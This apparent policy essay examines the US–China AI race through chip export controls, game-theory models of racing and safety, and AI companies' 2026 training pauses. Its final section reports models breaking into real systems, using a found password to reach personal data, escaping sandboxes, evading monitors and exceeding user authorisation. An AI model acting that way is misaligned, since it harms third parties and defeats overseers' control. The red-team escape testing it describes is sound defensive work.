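80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. These cards are normally used for games and design, and their performance falls just under the limits in the export rules.

Smugglers also bring chips into China. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

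Renting is the largest channel. Until November 2026, American rules appeared to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Tencent agreed to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was China's strongest model of the summer of 2026. According to Chris McGuire in the CFR discussion, the White House has said that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, using some data illicitly obtained from American laboratories.

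### How chip controls act, and why slowly

Some American export controls limit the sale of finished AI chips to China. Others limit China's access to what it needs to make its own, especially high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips require, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The controls on chips have changed often:

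- In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits.
- In October 2023 the department changed its technical test and closed that gap.
- In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
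- At the end of 2025 President Trump moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) lists an outside review of the chips and limits tied to Nvidia's sales to American customers, and says that Trump had attached a 25% fee to the approvals. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect China's own chipmakers. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China.

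A new control has little effect at first because companies keep the chips they already own. Heim and Huang pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies were still using data centres built before the restrictions, and that the restrictions would really be tested when those companies had to replace or enlarge them. Controls on machinery take even longer to have an effect, since they affect chips that China would have made years later. Advance warning weakens controls further. After news of the memory restrictions leaked in July 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory for several years.

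Single enforcement failures have also greatly weakened the controls. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, for Huawei through a proxy company. The paper equates their computing power to that of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, while the highest estimates of smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips.

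Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but by Epoch AI's count they stayed at least four months behind. His main argument still holds, though. A country short of chips can concentrate them on one impressive model and then have too few left for experiments, customers or the next model. Test scores for a country's best model are therefore a poor measure of whether chip controls work.

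### The rule on rented chips

The rental gap began with the wording of the October 2023 rule, which barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule left unclear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented Chinese customers time on them. Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia.

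On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close the gap. Its main provision, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from the effective date to get a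 licence, or until mid-February 2027 if counted from November 19.

The limit still allows useful work. Heim and Huang considered the H800 about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. On that basis, 750 chips could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3 needed in about five months. The rule is therefore more likely to hold back the much larger training runs of 2026 than to prevent another run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

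Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it authority to control it.

Early reports suggest the rule has had an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Citing Bloomberg, it says data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Both reports appeared within about two weeks of the rule, so they are better evidence of disruption than of any lasting change in Chinese models.

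### Three bills in December 2026

Congress may soon write parts of this policy into law. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips. The measures gained support as lawmakers examined Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Megaspeed faces allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

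The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) says the April version gave allied countries 150 days to adopt restrictions like the American ones before the United States imposed its own on their companies. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the latest version still starts with negotiation but no longer bans companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, and instead requires them to get American permission.

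The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access to chips in overseas data centres, which could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act would require some way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor stocks of them. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia announced in the week of the Senate's hearing on the company that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

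Senator Tim Scott approved the three measures on December 3, 2026, according to Eastland's sources. He was the last congressional leader whose approval they needed. The measures were not yet law, because Congress still had to release and pass the final defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. In 2025, however, a lobbying campaign backed by the White House got a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill.

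### Do controls buy time or build a competitor?

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If they spend the same amount either way, they get about 1.6 times less compute, which is worth a little over two months by the formula above. The benefit would be greater if controls also kept them from buying chips at any price.

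Tighter controls could achieve more. Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, argues that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's relation gives roughly the same range. Without distillation, the present ratio of 16 to 1 would give a lead of 13 months. If China eventually had only the chips it makes itself, and American output stayed 50 times as large, the lead would grow to about 18 months. A lead of 24 months would take a ratio of around 170 to 1. Allen, who favoured controls, also thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, even from extremely aggressive controls.

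Opponents argue that chip controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Lost sales also leave American chipmakers with less money for research.

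The satellite comparison is a fair warning, but Huawei, unlike those manufacturers, cannot yet buy or build what it needs. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Shipment figures also don't reflect how powerful each chip is. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) and Nvidia's Rubin chip at 50, in a low-precision format suited to running models.

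Beijing's response to the H200 also counts against the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. When the United States offered the H200, a better chip than Huawei could supply, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. China evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not the United States sells to it, though export controls give Chinese customers a stronger reason to accept inferior chips in the meantime.

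Both sides may be right about different periods. Controls reduce Chinese developers' compute within a year or two, while a chip industry that could replace Nvidia and ASML would take much longer to build. Someone who wants extra time for safety research before 2030 has good reason to accept that trade-off, though it looks worse if they expect the competition to last for decades.

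## Why rivals race when both fear the result

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, but they don't explain why the two countries would keep racing if both their leaders thought the race was dangerous. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. Racing may be each country's best response to what it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither raced. How hard it is to stop depends on which of two simple games describes their situation.

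### Two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race or to hold back. In the tables below, each cell gives the value of the outcome to the United States, then its value to China.

People usually compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025):

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
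|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is one point better in both cases, and the same goes for China. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

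The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, swaps the 3s and the 4s:

| Assurance game | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both countries fear the result of a race, the United States does best by racing if China races and holding back if China holds back, and the same is true for China. Both racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes. The countries can end up racing, the worse of the two, simply because neither is sure the other will hold back.

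The two games call for different policies. In an assurance game, each side only needs to be confident that the other is holding back, so inspections could solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must also change the payoffs, for instance with penalties that make racing alone unattractive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse isn't true.

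The tables differ only on whether racing alone is better than nobody racing. It seems better to someone who expects a lone winner to control its AI and dominate its rival, but not to someone who expects a hurried winner to lose control of its AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" to the prisoner's dilemma and rejects the comparison.

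The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. If China's leaders had the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, they would race whatever the United States did. American leaders who knew this would race too, even if their own payoffs were those of the assurance game.

When the same players meet many times, each can punish the other for racing and reward it for holding back, which can make a prisoner's dilemma work much like an assurance game. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round. The acceleration that worries Amodei would also leave less time to build trust through repeated dealings.

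### How much trust is enough

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperation. Let *a* be a country's payoff when both hold back, *b* its payoff when it holds back alone, *c* its payoff when it races alone, and *d* its payoff when both race. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In an assurance game this becomes

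*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

With the numbers in the table above, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so holding back is the better choice for each country only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough to make holding back the better choice.

The condition leads to five things that make cooperation likelier:

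- more trust that the other side will cooperate (a higher *p*)
- larger gains from mutual restraint (a higher *a*)
- a smaller loss for a country whose restraint the other doesn't return (a higher *b*)
- a smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint (a lower *c*)
- a worse result when everyone races (a lower *d*).

Askell and colleagues were writing about companies, but the list also applies to countries. A long lead raises *b* because a country far in front can hold back alone for a while and still be ahead, which is why Amodei wants one. When competitors are close, each has more to gain by exploiting the other's restraint, and each knows it, which also lowers trust. A company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to return the trust, so trust can build on itself or collapse.

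### The race to the precipice

Developers can also choose how much care to take, which the tables leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

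A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much each team minds another winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can do one of two things:

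1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
2. It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and since it then succeeds with about that probability, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/*e*, or complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more, without giving its rival a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. In their solution the leader chooses this maximum, since less safety would add risk without making it more likely to win.

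If complete safety takes 12 months longer than no precautions, and the leader is six months ahead, then Δ = 0.5.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Time the leader spends on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 7.5 months | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.8, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.9 would lose the race, because the second team's payoff would be almost 0.4 if it overtook the leader and only 0.18 if it let the leader win.

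Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, matches the first row. There, the leader spends exactly its six-month lead on safety because its rival would run any risk to avoid losing. With less enmity, the leader can spend more than six months, because the follower would rather let a careful rival win than take a larger risk itself. This holds only if the follower believes AI is dangerous. If it thought AI was perfectly safe, it would overtake whenever it could, and the leader could again spend no more than its lead.

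The paper also compares how much the teams know. These are the chances of disaster from its formulas when enmity is 1 and teams' capabilities vary between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

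The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is barely ahead must cut its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is low, though, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. If skill matters little compared with risk-taking, the teams take almost no precautions, whatever they know about capabilities.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

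In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. It models two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. Each state either pauses or races, and if the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

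Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. When the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas produce three situations:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if the other did, as in the assurance game.
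- If *C* is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

A leader is in a prisoner's dilemma if they think losing to the other country would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and in an assurance game if they think a catastrophe would be several times worse. The first boundary falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30% or if uncertainty about winning doubles.

Suppose the leader in this model is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time when both states make the same choice. It would then join a mutual pause for any value of *C*, but the follower would join only if *C* were at least 3.7. The follower has more reason to cheat because it has little chance of winning unless it races while the leader pauses. A longer American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to sign an agreement and Beijing less willing to keep it.

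Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and that conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is mostly American and British opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The exact thresholds also depend on the assumed 15% risk. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports the general idea, finding that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

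### Defensive measures that look like threats

A country that only wants to protect itself can still start a race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and that state's response leaves both worse off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI could make this dilemma severe. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. The two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and each may worry that the other is about to make a sudden leap.

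States have sometimes gone to war because they feared that a rival would soon become too strong. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the two countries might already fight over. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AI with general human-level abilities.

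Under the formula Δ/*e*, an attempt to gain time could reduce safety if it also increases the follower's enmity. The follower's enmity limits the leader's safety because the follower decides whether to overtake. Suppose that chip controls lengthen the American lead from six months to eight, but also make China mind an American victory more, raising its enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. If complete safety still takes 12 months, the level of safety the United States can maintain without prompting China to overtake falls from 0.83 to 0.74. Nobody has measured either country's enmity, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

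Secrecy looks better in Armstrong and colleagues' model than it does here. Their teams take more care when they know less, but the model leaves out war, which two countries might risk if each overestimated its own strength. In the assurance game, each country also needs to know whether the other is holding back, which is different from knowing how capable the other's AI is. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a country is holding back without revealing its AI's capabilities.

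### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It assumes, as advocates of racing must, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It then describes three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

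The race could start a war before either country builds superintelligence. Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. Better security would strengthen that motive, because the rival could no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work.

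The winner could also lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat a great power's military would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. It would have to improve very quickly to keep rivals from catching up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Even a system that obeyed its owners could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Building it quickly and in secret would give voters and legislators little chance to prevent one.

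Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, Askell and colleagues' condition implies that a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even very imperfect checks on an agreement could be good enough. However, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 10 and 2. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

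A rational government might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

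The argument works best against people who hold both assumptions. A government that expected better cyber weapons and faster science, but no decisive advantage, could compete for them with less fear of a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that trying to keep a general technological advantage is different from racing to superintelligence. A government that did expect a decisive advantage, but put the risks of war and loss of control at around 1%, would probably still prefer to win alone.

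### What a lead is worth

All these models depend on how bad losing would be. President Trump's answer, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei writes that he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. David Sacks's remark that every month counts implies a similar view. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

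Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case in 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. It might neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence work. An authoritarian government could use it to stay in power indefinitely. He also argued that a healthy lead would help with safety, because the leading country could use part of it to take extra precautions when AI was improving fastest.

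This argument works if a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does most AI research, even if today's gap in test scores matters little in itself. A country that waited for proof that such a lead was decisive might be unable to catch up.

James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that nuclear deterrence is so fragile. By Rendall and colleagues' account, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan would require the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. The plan would also need a government that wanted to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little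 sign of that in the Trump administration.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much being first matters. Katzke and Futerman draw on his 2023 article with Allan Dafoe, *Engines of power*, which compares AI to electricity. Technologies with many uses spread gradually through economies and armies, so a country can stay competitive without inventing them first. If AI follows this pattern, the United States would lose little from a short delay at the frontier. How widely its companies and armed forces used AI would matter more.

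This seems a good guide to AI's effects on manufacturing, which depend on new equipment and retrained workers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a model that can break into networks doesn't need new factories. China has usually caught up within months, which also suggests that neither side could keep an advantage for long at the present pace. That might change if AI began to improve much faster than a follower could copy the advances.

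Bauschard asks advocates of racing to name the capability they are worried about. An ability to attack American weapons systems and infrastructure in ways the United States couldn't detect or recover from would be a serious danger, unlike a higher place on a leaderboard. He also asks whether an advantage would survive countermeasures, work at scale and last beyond the next model release. He argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government, though Amodei does allow for both outcomes in China. If loss of control is the likelier result, both countries have reason to fear it, and the payoffs move closer to those of the assurance game.

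Talk of a race may also help create one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded, in work that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer reports that large technology companies promote the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

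These companies profit when fear of China keeps regulation light, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that they are false. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But this is one company's plan, not a national programme, and it doesn't establish what Beijing's own aims are.

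### Why no lead seems large enough

To apply Amodei's rule, somebody has to decide how large a lead the United States needs. Qian could not get a clear answer in Washington and thinks the implicit one is "the larger, the better". Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and doesn't say when it would be large enough.

Qian sees this mainly as a psychological problem. Tests have consistently put China behind, but people look elsewhere for signs that it is about to win. They mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. She gives several examples:

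- Some well-known Chinese researchers have gone home to lead AI work. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The shortage that limits Chinese AI is in advanced chips and memory.
- China is supposed to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Its large platforms keep their data to themselves, so Chinese and American developers train largely on the same internet.

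She thinks none of these advantages would let China turn a short American slowdown into an important lead. But each gives people a reason to dismiss the test results. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

There are also rational reasons to want a margin. Estimates of the lead are uncertain, China could steal a model, and progress could suddenly speed up. But those reasons would support a particular margin, such as nine months or a year, which others could dispute. Someone who can't name a sufficient lead is objecting to any slowdown, however far behind China is.

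## What companies do when safety costs them time

Companies face the same problem as countries, but they compete over shorter periods. American developers are so closely matched that a six-week pause may put one behind a rival. Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much such a delay would hurt a company. On October 26 of that year, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which had to describe its business in detail and disclose the risks to it.

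### What a delay costs

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals without the same restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warns that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Companies going public usually list many risks, so these warnings aren't forecasts, but Anthropic's business figures make them plausible.

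More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-week delay is almost a quarter of those six months. Most customers would probably keep using the older model while they waited, but some would find something better elsewhere. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

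Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when customers prefer a rival's models. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145% to about 45%, which is still fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to several unpopular Claude models and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with data retention, so the figures don't show how much the models' quality mattered.

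A company's bills continue during a delay. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2 billion every six weeks. A delay wouldn't waste all of that, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or improve existing models. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so it could afford a delay more easily than a smaller company.

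Investors may object to a delay, but they also worry about accidents. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. It also says a safety failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow.

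Staff can also leave over safety. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI's builders believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The State of AI, he had joined for the company's safety reputation and found its safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Amodei thinks recruitment encourages caution. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. If he is right, competition for researchers offsets some of the pressure from competition for customers.

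### What the written policies allow

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain their dangers. It argued that this gave it a commercial reason to build the safeguards early, since it would lose customers if a release were blocked. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out in 2025 that the policy was voluntary, that Anthropic judged its own compliance, and that it could change the policy at will.

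On February 24, 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic instead promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. It turned some of its own safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that a developer that pauses alone lets others lead frontier development. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is close to the rule Amodei later proposed for democracies.

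Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so. It must also announce the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a comparable system is available without protection. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

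The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents two companies with the same clause from driving each other's standards down. It protects less against a careless third company, because OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than that company's.

In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position with rough numbers. He supposes that quick development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the others won't stop, Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be right.

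### The delays of 2026

Despite these policies, both companies held back work or models several times in 2026.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months, from February to June, because of its cyber abilities. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in April that the model was too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The later restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 involved government officials, so they are weaker evidence of what companies will do by choice.

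**OpenAI's August pause.** After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also found it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had a "critical" level of cyber ability. On August 18 it said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, six days after that run restarted.

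During cybersecurity tests, an error left a testing environment connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model, which was pursuing an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to an outside system and reached someone's personal data. NDTV reports that Anthropic then suspended some cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic said in an August 31 post that this pause lasted several weeks.

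**OpenAI's September pause.** On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, according to the company, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A Reuters story carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but that doesn't fit an 11-day pause.

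OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

On September 28, OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra it had planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI set no new date, and by late October thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2 instead.

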